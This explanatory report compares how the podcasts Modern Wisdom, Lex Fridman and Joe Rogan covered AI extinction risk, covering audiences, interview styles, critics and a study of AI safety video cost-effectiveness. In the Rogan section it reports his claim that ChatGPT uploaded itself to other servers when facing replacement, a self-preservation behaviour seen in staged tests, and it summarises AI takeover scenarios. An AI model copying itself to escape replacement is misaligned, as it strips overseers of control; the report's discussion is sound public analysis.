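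Modern Wisdom ranked 17th on Spotify in the United States in 2025, according to a list on Primetimer. It ranked lower in both America and Britain than it did worldwide, where it was eighth. Many of the shows above it in each country were domestic ones, such as NPR's news programmes in America and *The Rest Is Politics* in Britain. Modern Wisdom probably outranked those shows worldwide because its listeners are spread over many countries.

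Where listeners live matters for the AI episodes because Yudkowsky asked voters to talk to their representatives about extinction. American listeners can pressure the government that oversees most of the leading AI companies. Listeners in Canada or Switzerland have less influence, though the kind of treaty he wants would also need support from other governments.

### How many heard about AI risk

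None of these totals separates the AI episodes from the other 99 per cent of the show. The fair test would be to compare each AI episode's views with the median, or middle value, for the ten or twenty episodes released around the same time. The median is better than the mean because one celebrity guest can raise the mean far above what is normal. The episodes need to be close in age because videos gain views for years, and by early December 2026 the Yudkowsky interview had been up for more than thirteen months and the AI debate for less than four. Clips need to be counted separately because an interview that did poorly at full length could still have produced a clip that millions of people saw.

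Channel totals can't replace that test, but they give a sense of scale. The channel added about 300 million views between 11 October 2025 and 14 November 2026, while Modern Wisdom released roughly 170 episodes. That is about 1.8 million views per episode, including views of clips, Shorts and older videos. Three of those episodes were mainly about AI and its dangers: Yudkowsky's, Harris's and the debate. If they did as well as the average, they and their clips drew a little over 5 million views, just under 2 per cent of the total.

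The real number could easily be half that or three times as much. Williamson promotes some guests far more than others, and a title about superhuman AI killing everyone may attract more people than an interview about sleep, or put them off. The number of viewers would be smaller than the number of views. Audio listeners would add to the total, though some of them would already be counted as viewers.

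Another way to estimate the audience is to consider how often regular followers listen. Williamson told Creator Science that he didn't expect everyone to like every episode, but hoped people would listen to two of the three he released each week. Someone who picked two of the three at random each week would have had about one chance in eighty of missing all four AI episodes released since August 2025. But people don't pick at random, and someone who comes to the show for advice on dating or training can see "AI" in the title and wait two days for the next episode.

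## Comparison with Lex Fridman and Joe Rogan, and evidence of influence

### How the argument reached large podcasts

Yudkowsky had been writing about the dangers of AI for about two decades before he took his argument to popular podcasts. He appeared on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, on 20 February 2023, according to Huberman Lab's *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had planned to start with ChatGPT and work through an agenda, but they abandoned it when they realised how bleak his conclusion was because, as Hoffman put it, "what was the point?"

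Adams then recorded a warning telling listeners to skip the episode if they weren't ready for an existential crisis. The warning appears in *Full Transcript*, a written version of the interview. Adams wanted to refute Yudkowsky but admitted he didn't know enough to. Hoffman had heard the same argument and said he was the sort of person who thinks "Oh, whatever" and gets on with his life.

Yudkowsky told them that ChatGPT itself posed no danger. He compared a superintelligence to a chess engine that plays on every board at once, so anyone who thinks they see a better move for it is wrong. He also described a specific disaster in which an AI pays someone to mix materials that become microscopic machines, and everyone on Earth later dies in the same second. With Williamson in 2025, he relied more on analogies like the Aztec and the ship. Listeners can't reject these analogies because one scenario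 seems far-fetched, but sceptics also have less to check.

Lex Fridman, a former AI researcher who hosts a long-form interview show, released his own Yudkowsky interview on 30 March 2023. Patel recorded his at about the same time, the day after *Time* published Yudkowsky's call for a moratorium on training more powerful AI. Yudkowsky told Patel he had assumed the public would never support a moratorium, until friends told him that people outside the tech industry were open to it. Patel spent four hours offering reasons for hope. He suggested, for instance, that a system trained on human writing might end up with something like human psychology. Yudkowsky replied that an actor who plays a character doesn't become that character.

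A second round of interviews began with the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Sam Harris interviewed Yudkowsky and Soares on 16 September about the book and why many prominent people in tech remain sceptical (*Can We Survive AI?*, 2025). Williamson's interview came out nearly six weeks later. *The Diary of a CEO*, which had covered the danger of extinction earlier in the year, interviewed Russell on 4 December, according to StationLM's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). That show had 21.9 million YouTube subscribers in November 2026, Podnews reported, almost five times as many as Williamson's.

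Modern Wisdom only partly belonged to this wave. Williamson interviewed Russell eighteen months before the Bankless episode, so he wasn't following a trend then. In July 2023 he did run an episode on a question many people were asking, and the notes to Modern Wisdom's *#650* (2023) include "how legitimate are the concerns". But his guest, Miller, was an evolutionary psychologist, and Yudkowsky didn't come on until two and a half years after his Fridman interview. Williamson played a small part in the 2023 round and a larger one in 2025. He continued in 2026 with Tristan Harris and the debate, when there was no Yudkowsky book to promote.

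### Three hosts and their audiences

| | Williamson | Fridman | Rogan |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube subscribers, late 2026 | 4.51 million | 5.08 million | 21.2 million |
| Early episode on AI risk | Stuart Russell, 2021 | Max Tegmark, 2018 | Nick Bostrom, 2019 |
| Episodes mainly about AI and its dangers | At least seven | At least five | At least three |
| Host's own view | Alarmed, but gave Harris no probability | Optimistic, with about a 10 per cent chance of doom | Doubts that anyone can control it |
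| How he presses guests | Mostly on remedies | On the steps of the argument | Lightly |

The episode counts are minimums, and deciding what counts as an AI episode takes as much judgement for Fridman's and Rogan's podcasts as for Williamson's. Rogan, a comedian, brings up AI with all sorts of guests. Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan's Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI* mentions Elon Musk, academics and cage fighters.

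Rogan's audience is by far the largest of the three. His channel had about 20 million subscribers in August 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Anti-Trump podcast MeidasTouch is rivaling Joe Rogan*, and 21.2 million on 1 December 2026, according to CreatorDB's *Joe Rogan* (2026). Net Influencer cites a Forbes figure of more than 80 million downloads and views a month across roughly 15 episodes, or over 5 million per episode. Williamson's channel gets about 1.8 million YouTube views per episode released, but this figure isn't directly comparable because it leaves out audio and includes clips and old videos.

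Fridman and Williamson are much closer in subscriber numbers. CreatorDB's *Lex Fridman* (2026) shows that Fridman's channel gained 40,000 subscribers in the ninety days to 1 December, or about 13,000 a month. Williamson's has been gaining about 47,000 a month. If both channels kept growing at these rates, Williamson would overtake Fridman in roughly a year and a half.

However, Fridman uploads only about one video a fortnight, while Williamson releases three episodes a week, so each of Fridman's probably matters more to his audience. Glasp's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) recorded 1.8 million views for Fridman's interview with Yudkowsky. That matches Williamson's average per episode, but Fridman's figure is for a single full-length video, so more people probably started that interview than start a typical full episode of Modern Wisdom.

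### The same guest on two shows

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity at more than 99.9 per cent. Fridman interviewed him in June 2024 and Rogan in July 2025. Yampolskiy made much the same case to both, which makes it easier to see what each host contributed.

According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman began by putting his guest in context, telling listeners that engineers building the best AI systems tend to put the chance of doom at 1 to 20 per cent. He added that he was excited about the future and believed it would be good, but that nobody should ignore the risks.

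Fridman then questioned the argument one step at a time. Yampolskiy pointed out that people had managed to make every large language model do something its developers didn't intend. Fridman said it was a big leap from there to killing billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that today's systems do limited damage because they have limited abilities, and that the damage would grow as their abilities did.

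Fridman asked how a superintelligence would kill everyone. Yampolskiy thought this was the wrong question, since squirrels plotting against humans would never think of the methods humans have. Fridman argued that there are only so many ways to do this, and that people could study them and prepare defences. Yampolskiy conceded that defenders could keep up for a while, but said that the gap in intelligence would eventually be too big, and that an attacker needs to find only one weakness.

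Fridman also argued that most bad outcomes wouldn't involve extinction. Humans might live like animals in a zoo, entertained and powerless. When Yampolskiy worried that people would lose their sense of purpose once machines did every job, Fridman pointed out that people still play chess against each other even though computers are far better at it. Fridman's arguments didn't change Yampolskiy's mind, but they showed listeners how much of his near-certainty depends on a claim about systems that don't exist yet.

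Rogan asked the same question about how AI might kill everyone. Yampolskiy said he couldn't predict what a system thousands of times smarter than him would come up with, and Rogan replied "Jesus," according to Speak's machine transcript, *#2345*. Rogan had already said that he felt "gaslit" by people who claim they can control AI, and that he didn't think they believed it themselves. In the first 15 minutes, he came closest to objecting when he mentioned that the investor Marc Andreessen and others call this fearmongering. Yampolskiy answered that computer scientists routinely plan for the worst case, and Rogan asked what the worst case was.

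Rogan also made an alarming claim of his own, that ChatGPT had started uploading itself to other servers when its makers planned to replace it. Researchers had reported similar behaviour in tests they had staged, but neither Rogan nor Yampolskiy mentioned the staging. Yampolskiy then told him that machine learning experts in surveys put the chance of doom at 30 per cent, higher than the range given to Fridman's listeners, which stopped at 20 per cent. Rogan didn't question the figure.

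Rogan's sympathy for the doom argument probably wasn't new. He had interviewed Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, in December 2023, more than two years before Harris went on Modern Wisdom.

Fridman has been interested in AI risk for longer than the others. He says in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Max Tegmark* that Tegmark, whom he describes as outspoken about existential risk, was his first guest. Tegmark returned in April 2023 to argue for a halt to AI development. El Cronista reported that Fridman later told Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, in an interview that he put the chance of doom at about 10 per cent. Pichai accepted that the risk was real but gave no number.

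Fridman's interview with Yudkowsky also had a different structure from Williamson's. In the outline on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *#368* page, the section on how AI might kill people starts after 95 minutes and lasts 52 minutes. It comes after long discussions of GPT-4, open-source release, how to define general intelligence, and alignment. Williamson's interview was less than half as long as Fridman's and started with extinction. A newcomer might find that easier to follow, but would hear less about why Yudkowsky thinks alignment is so difficult.

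Williamson falls somewhere between the other two. He reacted to Harris's stories about AI much as Rogan reacted to Yampolskiy's, and left several numbers unchallenged. But he was more persistent than Rogan, at least about whether an international agreement could work. Only Fridman spent much time testing whether the catastrophe would happen at all. His background in machine learning must have helped, though many of his questions to Yampolskiy needed no technical knowledge.

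### Reactions to Modern Wisdom's AI episodes

One LessWrong user said Williamson's interview with Yudkowsky was the best they had ever seen Yudkowsky communicate the dangers of AI. The user thought Yudkowsky's analogies were getting sharper and his unusual mannerisms less distracting, and praised Williamson for keeping him on track. Another user didn't think the whole interview was worth the time and asked for the new parts. Someone replied that Yudkowsky had mainly used analogies from his book.

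These are informed opinions, but Yudkowsky started LessWrong, and many of its readers already know his arguments well. They can judge whether he explained himself clearly, but are badly placed to judge whether he would convince someone who usually listens to Modern Wisdom for advice on sleep. His supporters may also value an interviewer who keeps him on track more than one who tests his claims, though some do want harder tests. One admirer of Yudkowsky's interview with Patel hoped he would next face more knowledgeable opponents, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

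Trade coverage of Williamson focuses more on how he built the show. Everything-PR attributes its success to consistency, strong guests and clear positioning. These are business strengths and don't help much in judging the AI interviews. Everything-PR also calls Modern Wisdom a top-five podcast worldwide, but Spotify ranked it eighth.

### The case against AI doom coverage

Some critics think the whole genre gives AI companies too much credit. Ed Zitron, who writes about the tech industry and hosts the podcast *Better Offline*, argues that generative AI costs far more than it earns and that the media repeat its makers' promises too readily. If he is right, a long interview about machines too powerful to control is free advertising, because it presents a disappointing product as the first step toward such machines.

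In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker argues more broadly that superintelligence, like Mars colonies and immortality, is a vision that appeals to tech billionaires and has little science behind it. He doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine can keep increasing. He also thinks that speculation about the far future distracts people from harm that technology companies are doing now.

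Newport, a computer scientist and writer, objects that the doom argument assumes a superintelligence exists and then reasons carefully about what it would do. The careful reasoning can make the conclusion feel well supported even if nobody has shown that such a machine is coming. A language model produces text a piece at a time, and people write the programs that turn its text into actions.

The theory that warnings about AI are advertising fits Yudkowsky poorly, since he wants governments to ban the product. Rogan and Yampolskiy made the opposite accusation, that people in AI companies believe they can keep the technology under control because they hold stock options. Neither accusation settles whether the technology can be controlled, because a claim can be useful to a company and still be true.

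Newport's point about the missing first step is the strongest of these criticisms, but it has weakened. He suggested in 2025 that language models might not get much better, and they have improved quickly since. Companies now also let models work for hours with little supervision, so it is less reassuring than it was that people wrote the surrounding program. The doom argument also never depended on language models alone. Yudkowsky told Bankless he hoped the technology would level off and a ten-year "AI winter" would follow. He didn't expect this, because even if most of the money going into AI achieved nothing, a small fraction could still pay for a breakthrough.

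Becker's complaint about distraction doesn't fit Modern Wisdom very well, because Harris spent much of his interview on jobs and political power. A stronger criticism is that the show gives the other side too little time. Newport could have argued against the doom argument at length when he was a guest, but the conversation was about other effects of AI.

### Do these interviews change minds?

Adams and Hoffman are a small example of how differently people can react to the same interview. One was shaken and the other was mostly unmoved, a difference that view counts don't measure.

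Political influence is just as hard to trace. The forum post *Joe Rogan on AI Safety* (Michael_2358, 2025) describes Rogan spending about twelve minutes of a June 2025 episode on the subject. Rogan was appalled by a provision in a budget bill that would have stopped American states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. State officials from both parties were already campaigning against the provision, and the timing alone doesn't show that Rogan changed any votes.

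Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to measure the cost-effectiveness of AI safety videos. They multiplied each channel's views by the length of its videos and by the share of a video that people watch, which they put at 33 per cent where they had no better data. They then adjusted the total for how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how closely the message matches what a donor wants people to hear. Finally, they divided the result by cost, including the value of unpaid work.

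Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and YouTube advertising about 8. Well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes generally did better than long podcasts or very short clips, although *Cognitive Revolution*, one of the top performers, is a podcast that earns money from sponsors.

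The adjustments make a big difference. Robert Miles, whom almost everyone named first when asked about AI safety YouTubers, had an estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for about $1 million, or 32 viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen gave his audience a weight of 12, partly because three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. That weight alone raises the figure to about 380. Those three people's accounts are the study's closest evidence that a video changed what someone did, but it is impossible to know whether they would have entered the field anyway.

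Some of the data were also unreliable. Michael, a creator whose work they had rated poorly, said they had undercounted his short videos by a factor of ten and included too many weeks of work in his costs. His corrected score was 389, up from the published 18. Abramovitch was willing to correct data but defended the cost estimates, saying he had counted everyone's unpaid time.

Michael's most useful objection was that people watched on average only 12 per cent of his most popular podcasts, about a third of what the study assumed. Williamson's Yudkowsky interview runs for about an hour and a half, so the average viewer would see 30 minutes of it at the study's rate and 11 at Michael's. Either way, that viewer would hear about extinction and leave long before the discussion of how to stop it, which starts at 78 minutes. Some people do watch to the end, and Modern Wisdom's audience may be more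 patient than most, but many who click on the interview may hear about the danger without hearing what could be done about it.

Even so, a guest appearance on a big show can be very good value by this measure. If a 90-minute interview got a million plays and people watched a third of it on average, that would be 30 million viewer-minutes, nearly as many as the study estimated for everything Miles had made in ten years. If they watched only 12 per cent, it would still be about 11 million. Sponsors pay for the show, so the guest mainly gives up an afternoon.

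But viewer-minutes measure attention, and someone can watch for half an hour and still disagree. None of this evidence isolates the effect of Modern Wisdom. Asking its listeners whether they worry about AI wouldn't either, because many of them probably also follow *The Diary of a CEO* and could have heard a similar warning from Russell there. A better test would be to randomly assign people to hear either the Yudkowsky interview or an unrelated episode, then ask both groups about AI immediately afterwards and again a few months later.
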